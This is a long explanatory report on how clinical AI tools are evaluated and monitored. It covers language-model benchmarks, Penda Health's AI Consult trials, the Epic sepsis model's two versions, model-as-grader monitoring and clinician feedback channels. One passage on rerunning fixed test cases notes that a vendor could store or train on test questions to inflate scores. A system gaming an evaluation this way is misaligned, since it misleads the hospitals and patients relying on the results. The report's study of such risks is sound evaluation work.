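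The current version of the study, from mid-2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools did better than the general models. Recommending nothing would have been more harmful than following the advice of any of the language models.

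Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that Doximity Ask, an assistant for doctors, came first among systems that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first version of the benchmark tested 31 older models. PPC Land reports that the best of them made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40. One answer can contain several errors, so these counts cannot be compared with the percentages for the newer version.

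The high share of omissions is partly due to the method. The researchers can count every necessary action that a model leaves out, but they can count a harmful recommendation only if it matches one of the listed options. The grading program also often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. But the severe ones are harder to dismiss, because three physicians had agreed that leaving out the action could seriously harm the patient.

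The percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not how often patients were injured. Doctors add their own knowledge, but they also leave out good advice. In an accompanying experiment, 101 physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often omitted appropriate actions that it had suggested.

To test the effect of wording, specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, which produced 1,000 further test items. The clinical tools' worst scores across these variants fell less than those of the general models. General models did best with a prompt that asked for a complete answer, while many of the clinical tools did better without it. A hospital that tests a product with one prompt and uses it with another may therefore get a misleading test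 result.

MedSafe-Dx tested newer models on 900 synthetic patients. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8. Cortico Health could not reliably distinguish between the top five. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored −116.6, which is lower than the score for sending every patient for prompt attention. The test does not cover the rest of a care plan, where most of the omissions in NOHARM occurred.

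### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. They often ignored advice that was correct and useful.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge. The redesign introduced new faults. In testing, acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, which could produce a series of inappropriate pop-ups. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

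Penda and OpenAI then compared clinicians with and without the tool between January and April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access. Those clinicians handled 20,589 visits, and the others handled 18,990. The software also generated advice for the others but did not show it. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The results in the table exclude the first month, which Penda had set aside for clinicians to get used to the tool.

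| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. Physicians who disagree about individual visits can still detect a difference between two large groups of visits, because many of their disagreements cancel out. But OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, so independent results are stronger evidence.

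Showing clinicians the alerts did not at first reduce the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which was 35% to 40% whether or not the clinician could see the alert. After Penda coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

### Effects on patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later trial that tested whether better records meant healthier patients. At 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered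 a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups' patients were unevenly distributed among the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a benefit that large unlikely but leave a small one possible. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

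A tool like this can still make a large difference to a few people. Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, said AI Consult helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). But detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 admissions and deaths in the AI Consult trial to the tool, which is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare injuries.

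The trial also confirmed that clinicians disregard much of the advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases.

Experts who read 2,000 of the trial's records still rated the AI Consult group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The Nigerian study suggests one reason why better records may not lead to better outcomes. In that study, a health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving the model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

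The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who had only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the useful ones. A language model may therefore make a record more coherent without making the care much better. These health workers were treating a wider range of patients than they had been trained to treat, so the result may not apply to doctors.

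### Reviewing samples and collecting ratings

The most direct way to monitor such a system is to have physicians read a sample of its advice. Penda did this with 100 early cases from the first version and found no unsafe answers among the 99 it could assess. Even at face value, this is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3%. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a 3% rate could mean 30 unsafe answers daily.

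The physicians who later reviewed 1,469 visits found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. If the rate had been the same during the audit, a random sample of 99 would have contained no harmful answers only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool or its use had changed in the meantime. A hospital that reports "no unsafe answers" should at least have a second group of physicians grade some of the same cases. The Nigerian study also shows that reviewers who see only the notes can miss whatever the clinician failed to ask or write down.

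Ratings from users cost much less. Clinicians rated 19,493 of AI Consult's answers during the 2025 comparison, and 94.5% of the ratings were positive. About 13% were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still changing the instructions, and 4% to 7% were negative after that. Tracking ratings over time can reveal a sudden deterioration. Ratings are much less useful for finding omissions, because clinicians have to know what is missing to complain about it. Clinicians are also unlikely to complain about bad advice they have accepted. In the review of 1,469 visits, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final record.

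Patients' reactions can also be misleading. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted a drug they did not need and were satisfied when they got it.

### A second model as grader

No hospital could afford to have physicians grade every answer a language model gives, but a second model can grade them all. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) therefore proposes a jury of several models. Whether a model can replace a physician as a grader depends on what it has to judge about the answer.

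In NOHARM, the grading program compares an answer with a list of actions that physicians have already rated. On 1,410 such judgements, its agreement with physicians (κ = 0.80) was slightly above that between physicians (κ = 0.78). This is good evidence that a model can recognise whether an answer includes a given action. But someone still has to write the list, and a hospital has no such list for a new patient.

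At Penda, two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, had the harder task of judging whether a visit contained an error. For errors in history-taking, their agreement with physicians was low (κ = 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3), but agreement between two physicians was about as low (κ = 0.26). The models' ratings also generally showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings and by 12.7% according to the physicians'. Clinicians had revised their notes in response to feedback from one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model may have rated the notes more favorably because of those revisions.

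AI Consult's own colours are also a kind of grade, and the physician ratings provide a check on them. The table shows the share of visits in which physicians found an error, by the last colour that AI Consult assigned:

| Type of error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

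The colours carry some information about history, diagnosis and treatment but none about the choice of tests. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green tick, although some of these may only reflect their own disagreements. If physicians in a monitoring programme read only the red cases, they would miss these errors.

Choosing a grader from a different company may help. In the NOHARM study, results were on average 2.6 percentage points better when one model revised another's advice than when a model reviewed its own. The quality of the model that wrote the final answer mattered more, and adding a weak reviewer could make the advice worse. Two models can still miss the same errors, so physicians need to read some of the cases that the grader passes.

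### Rerunning fixed cases after a version change

A hospital can detect changes in a model by keeping a set of test cases and rerunning them whenever the supplier installs a new version. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the patients cannot explain a change in the answers. Running each case several times shows how much the answers vary by chance.

The set has to be fairly large. Rewording the same case ten times tests whether the model is consistent, but adds little information about other medical problems. If n is the number of items, m the number of versions of each case, and ρ the correlation between results on versions of the same case, the items are worth about

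n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. NOHARM has 1,100 items in groups of 11, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.85, so it is worth roughly 116 to 183 independent cases.

Suppose a hospital reruns 100 cases on a new version of its language model. The new version gives dangerous advice in eight cases where the old one was safe, and safe advice in two where the old one was dangerous. If the two versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the new version is worse. But physicians can read the eight dangerous answers and decide whether the hospital should accept the new version.

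The supplier of a system must not have the cases used to test it. The NOHARM researchers published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how a system trained on the test cases would score, they trained a small model on the public ones. It answered those almost perfectly and did clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern.

A hospital also needs to know when to run the test. Agweyu and colleagues identify the exact model in their trial, the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and caution that their results are tied to it. Other products have no stable version to test. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity refreshes its index of medical literature daily and uses physicians' edits to improve future answers. These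 updates may well improve the advice, but a test result from March is weak evidence about the product in June. A hospital would have to rerun its cases on a schedule for such a product.

One company told the NOHARM researchers that it had been updating its product during the test and asked for another attempt. The researchers published both results. Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, which makes a competing tool, told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not permit retests of systems with perfect memories. Keeping the cases private reduces the risk that a system has seen them before, but a company can still store the questions it receives during the first test. For automated testing of the clinical tools, the researchers therefore asked for connections that retain no data.

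Tests on fixed cases also cannot reveal faults that arise only in daily use. AI Consult had passed extensive testing, but when Penda's staff sat with clinicians during the first month, they discovered that its advice arrived too late. Simultaneous requests had slowed the system, and the engineers had to rewrite part of the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

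## The Epic Sepsis Model and the correction of its first version

Penda's staff could sit beside the clinicians who used AI Consult, but Epic Systems supplies its sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals and seldom sees what happens to their patients. The model's history since 2018 is therefore a harder test of whether a developer learns of errors found in hospitals and improves its product.

### Version 1 and the Michigan test

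Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, after developing and testing it on 405,000 patient encounters. The model used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate a risk, and every hospital received the same weights. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to a Wired article quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), nobody had validated it independently.

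In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

Even correct alerts often came too late to be useful. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

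### Why version 1 did worse than reported

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the problem to how Epic labelled sepsis cases in the training data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise them. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. But Epic could not have discovered the problem by testing the model against its own label, just as tests against spending could not reveal the bias in the care-management algorithm.

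Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise and trigger an alert about something the doctor already knew. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. They evaluated 77,582 Michigan stays three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

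| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before those criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. If an evaluation includes all the scores, the model therefore gets credit for the clinicians' own suspicions.

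The model's use of those orders explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. So more than half of the Epic model's fall would probably have occurred even if it had not used orders, because hospitals have less data early in a stay.

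Version 1's performance also varied widely between hospitals. Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine US hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUROC for each hospital. The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the bottom of Epic's range. The model was least able to rank patients where sepsis was most common, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did.

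### Epic's reply in 2021

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to the company, the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Epic also said that their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. The company told TechTarget that the model had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did. It cited the same 183 patients as ones staff might otherwise have missed.

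The argument about the threshold is weak because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher one would have missed more cases than the two thirds already missed. A Michigan hospital committee had chosen a score of 6 for the hospital's own alerts, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. Tuning could have changed the threshold and how staff responded to alerts, but it could not have improved the ranking of patients because the model's weights were fixed.

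Epic made a stronger argument when it compared the model with the alternatives, since a mediocre model can still improve on what a hospital already has. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic cited a study from the University of Colorado's health system that found the model more accurate than the early warning score in use there.

Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Administrators could have learned from these that antibiotic orders raised the score, but they needed to compare scores with outcomes to learn how often the model would be wrong about their patients. Singh argued that Epic's models deserved extra scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which hospitals run competing models.

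### The redesign and its timing

Epic released version 2 in August 2022, according to the company's statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to November 2022.

The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began to recommend training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use. Patel and colleagues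 report that Epic advises using at least 35,000 encounters for this training.

These changes address all three problems that outside researchers had described. But Epic told Becker's that it had begun work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted the project.

It could still have influenced the design over the following year and a half. Epic may also have heard similar complaints from customers earlier, since Michigan had turned off the alerts in April 2020 during the COVID-19 surge. Epic's own engineers may also have found the faults. The company said only that it wanted to improve the software and that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before Epic released version 1, so the company had some time to reconsider its label. Only Epic's internal records could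 show which explanation is right.

### Tests of version 2

The best evidence that version 2 is more accurate comes from the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 produced the alerts, while version 1 calculated scores for the same patients in the background. At 60% sensitivity, the results were:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
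| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PPV | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. The comparison somewhat favours version 2, because Epic trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Orders prompted by its alerts may also have counted towards the diagnosis, but Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2.

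All four systems used tuned copies, so their results cannot separate the benefit of tuning from that of the new design. But Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy, and its AUROC of 0.86 for whole stays is within the range of the tuned copies. This suggests that the redesign accounts for much of the improvement, although the comparison is between different hospitals.

Version 2 also depends much less on clinicians having already recognised sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they excluded scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores after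 the first lactate order, so the model may still rely partly on doctors' suspicions.

Epic's own figures have become more reliable. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's internal tests of version 2 gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 and PPVs of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Their own evaluation found a PPV of 20% at the same sensitivity.

The definition of sepsis still makes a large difference. Dutta and colleagues also found an AUROC of 0.94 when they checked the scores against the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, but 0.85 against one designed for public health surveillance. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore get quite different results from equally good models.

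### Cases without a blood count

The published sensitivity leaves out many patients who already have sepsis when they arrive. Epic found that version 2's scores vary too much during the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, and advises ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without this test. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at Michigan.

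The model cannot warn staff about these patients before sepsis begins. If they count as missed cases, a sensitivity of 60% falls to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Clinicians may recognise many of these patients without help because the patients are already very ill. But the model will catch fewer than 60% of all sepsis cases at a hospital, and faster blood tests might help the hospital more than a new threshold.

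### Counting stays or counting predictions

Version 2 calculates a score every 15 minutes. If a patient's score remains above the threshold for two days and sepsis never develops, that counts as one false alarm when results are counted by hospital stay, but 192 when they are counted by prediction. Wong and colleagues calculated results both ways, using the threshold that gave each site 60% sensitivity by stay. For the individual predictions, they checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours.

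| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC by stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC by prediction | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| PPV by stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV by prediction | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| High scores per correct one | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Tuttle and colleagues explain why counting stays makes a model look better. Their count by stay left out any false alarms raised more than eight hours before the onset of sepsis. The model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

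Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC by prediction of 0.62, much lower than those at the four health systems. One likely reason is that they compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results. High scores and new cases of sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, so a model can do well in a comparison that pools all hours partly because it gives new arrivals higher scores. The lack of local tuning may also have contributed to the lower AUROC.

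The right count depends on what the hospital wants staff to do. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital can reasonably count any later sepsis as a success, and one in four to eight high scores is then correct. If a nurse is expected to act on the alert immediately, 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one is a more realistic guide. Muting repeated alerts reduces interruptions, but the PPV remained low when Wong and colleagues simulated muting them for eight hours.

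### Hospitals that kept version 1

Many hospitals kept using version 1 after Epic released version 2. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, three years after Epic released its replacement. Michigan used version 1 for its alerts until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. Local training takes data and staff time, which may explain some of the delay, but the studies did not survey hospitals about why they waited.

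This matters for interpreting the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues, which combined outside tests of Epic's predictive models published up to August 2025:

| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

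An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system test of the new sepsis model. That is correct, but the version 1 result was still relevant to more than 100 organisations. The spokesperson also agreed that hospitals should validate and adapt such models locally, which was much more conciliatory than Epic's reply in 2021.

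The combined figure for sepsis comes from 11 results, nine from Lyons's network of hospitals and two from Michigan. The Michigan results cover overlapping periods, so the analysis probably counts some patients twice. It also omits a study by Cull and colleagues that found an AUROC of 0.83. The large gap for end-of-life care is partly due to two of the three outside studies including only cancer patients, whose risks are harder to tell apart. In the third, which covered people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.82.

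More than 90% of the variation in each model's results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't use the combined figure to predict its own result. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients first.

Outside evaluation exposed the faults of version 1 and later confirmed that version 2 was better, but it was slow. The Michigan paper appeared about three years after the release of version 1, and the four-system study more than three years after the release of version 2. Hospitals had the scores and outcomes they needed for a local check long before either study appeared.

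### Effects on patients

None of these accuracy studies shows whether the redesign saved lives. Evidence on version 1 is mixed. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose mild cases more often. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which using the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

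In a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, patients whose early warning alerts were shown to both doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients whose alerts were hidden. Yasir Tarabichi, one of the researchers, argued that tests of a score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals use it. The pharmacists' involvement may have mattered as much as the score, so the trial does not show that a more accurate score alone would help patients.

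The four health systems later replaced version 1 with version 2 and left the rest of their alert procedures unchanged. Randomly assigning patients to one version or the other could have shown whether version 2 reduced deaths, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure this.

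## How clinicians' feedback reaches developers

Epic may have learned about the faults of its first sepsis model from its customers, but outsiders cannot trace how a nurse's complaint would have reached the company's engineers. Other hospitals and developers have published more about their feedback channels. A clinician usually tells someone in the hospital first, and that person passes the feedback on only if they understand it and know who can change the software.

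### Comments on overridden alerts

When a clinician dismisses an alert, the software often prompts for a reason and provides a free-text box. Hospitals collect these comments for audits, but the people who maintain the alerts may never read them. Some clinicians use the box to leave a decision to a colleague, although other users often cannot see these comments, as Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) note in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*.

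At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that included Brigham and Women's, a student reading such comments noticed by chance that some were furious. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) investigated whether the angry clinicians' complaints were justified. Of the 282 rules that showed at least one alert between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 received ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments on each of these rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

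Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were broken and another 13 ignored important information in the patient's chart. Together, these 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules in use. The true share could be higher, because nobody examined the rules with few comments. A rule counted as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so the 27% does not measure how often these rules went wrong.

The comments often pointed to the cause as well. One alert warned that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A clinician complained that the patient's potassium was a normal 4.3. The alert turned out to fire whenever the laboratory sent text instead of a number. After the repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed it in a different class. A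 third recommended blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops.

Partners had 36,369 comments on the 120 rules, so Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to decide which rules to check first. Picking 20 rules at random would have turned up about 12 with a fault. The 20 rules with the most comments per alert included only 8 faulty ones, perhaps because clinicians also comment to justify sensible overrides. Ranking the rules by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested annoyance found 16, and a trained text classifier found 17. The researchers had built the word list from the same hospitals' comments, so it may work less well elsewhere. Partners chose a simpler solution and began emailing its maintenance team all the new comments each day, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

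The comments clinicians write when they override alerts can expose a rule that has been wrong from the start. Changes in the number of alerts would not reveal such an error. However, clinicians cannot comment in this way on an alert that fails to appear, and the usefulness of comments also depends on local habits. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians entered free text in fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter.

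### Rating buttons

Language-model tools usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a university hospital in Brussels built to search and summarise patients' records. Users could rate an answer, pick a reason and add a comment. The project team dealt with reported problems as they arrived and reviewed them all in a monthly meeting.

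During a one-month pilot of a hospital's assistant, 28 physicians rated 47 of its 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it over five months and left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of the answers. The physicians in the pilot had volunteered and knew that the team was watching, so they probably made more effort to rate answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that ratings alone are not enough to supervise a tool in routine use, and suggest reviewing random conversations as well.

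Developers also learn little from a rating about what was wrong. One physician in Brussels gave an answer a thumbs up but complained that it had described an eye operation incorrectly. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a test of Epic's tool for summarising notes at the University of California, San Diego. Epic required a positive or negative rating for each summary, and the hospital encouraged its ten testers to add free text.

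The testers rated 133 summaries as positive and 75 as negative. In their comments, they mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information 5 times. Some of the criticism concerned summaries with a positive rating. In one summary, a heart-valve disease that the cardiologist had called severe was described as moderate. From the ratings alone, a developer would know that testers were dissatisfied with about a third of the summaries, but not that omissions were the main problem.

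### Comparison with the radiology report

Radiologists record their own conclusions about every scan, so a program can compare these with the AI's output without asking anyone for a rating. Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues (2020), who worked for the imaging company Philips, proposed such a system in *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring*. While dictating, the radiologist says "hyperlink" to link a phrase, such as the description of an aneurysm, to its location on the image. The software removes information that identifies the patient and sends the image and the finding to a central server, which compares them with the AI's result. The developer can use the disagreements to improve the algorithm, and hospitals receive a warning if agreement drops.

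This method covers scans the AI did not flag, which ratings and override comments mostly miss. It also allows a problem at one hospital to be used to warn others. But Benjamin and colleagues described a design and had no results from a working network, and their employer had a commercial interest in the idea. The comparison also assumes the radiologist's report is correct, which is a serious weakness if the radiologist has already seen the AI's answer.

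### Help desks and committees

Many clinicians who want to report a fault call the help desk, file a safety report or contact someone they know on the software team. Such reports uncovered far more of the 68 alert malfunctions from 14 US sites than the comments clinicians enter when they override an alert, which uncovered only five. Hospital staff can correct a rule that they wrote. With a vendor's model, they may be able to change the threshold or turn off the alerts, as Michigan did during the pandemic, but only the vendor can change the model itself.

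Larger changes usually go to a committee. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's who use, request, approve or build alerts. Every month, the software team reviews alerts that clinicians accept 1% of the time or less, and takes some of them back to the committee that approved them. The committee is often reluctant to give up an alert it once recommended. The hospital retires zero to two of its thousands of alerts each month.

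One clinical leader told Khan and Schnipper that users had no way to say what was going wrong apart from the comment box, where the comments were mostly "very angry". The leader's hospital group had started the daily email of comments about five years earlier. The email may have lapsed, or the leader may not have known about it. The comments may also still lead to repairs of broken rules but not to changes in rules that work as designed and annoy users. The software team counts an alert as successful if it fires according to its logic, so by that standard a complaint that an alert is useless does not describe a fault. One member of the team called an acceptance rate of 20% "really good".

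A committee works better when it includes people who know how clinicians use the alerts it reviews. The Mayo Clinic review in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* began with a panel of more than 30 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and software staff. Of 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for almost half of all overrides, so the panel could discuss the most overridden ones in a single session. Nobody on the panel could explain one of these alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection. Overrides of this alert had risen sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site.

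Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. The explanation came from talking with people at the site. Mayo had just ended universal masking, which changed the precautions that patients needed. The alert was also originally a tool for infection-control staff, and bedside nurses, many of them new, felt that this surveillance was not their job. The review recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting anyone. It doesn't report alert counts after any redesign, so the benefit is unknown.

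### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Users and developers were more closely connected at Duke University's hospital. After nurses ignored most alerts from its earlier warning system, Duke developed its own sepsis model and introduced it in the emergency department. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, Sepsis Watch. The model scores each patient every hour, and a nurse from the rapid response team watches the results on a tablet. The nurse phones the emergency physician about every high-risk patient, and the physician decides whether to treat.

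Two of these nurses helped design the system, and a small group used it first. After a month, the developers presented the group's feedback to a committee of nursing, medical and technical leaders, which led to a few changes in how staff worked. Two months into the pilot, the developers released a second version of the interface in response to sessions with users. The committee met every month and discussed cases in which staff had failed to diagnose or treat sepsis. It could decide on changes itself.

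An anthropologist also spent more than 30 hours observing staff and conducted 27 interviews, which gave the team information that a comment box would not have collected. Nurses, for example, had started to open the patient's full record before phoning the physician so that they could answer questions. The designers had not planned this step, but it helped the system fit into the department's work.

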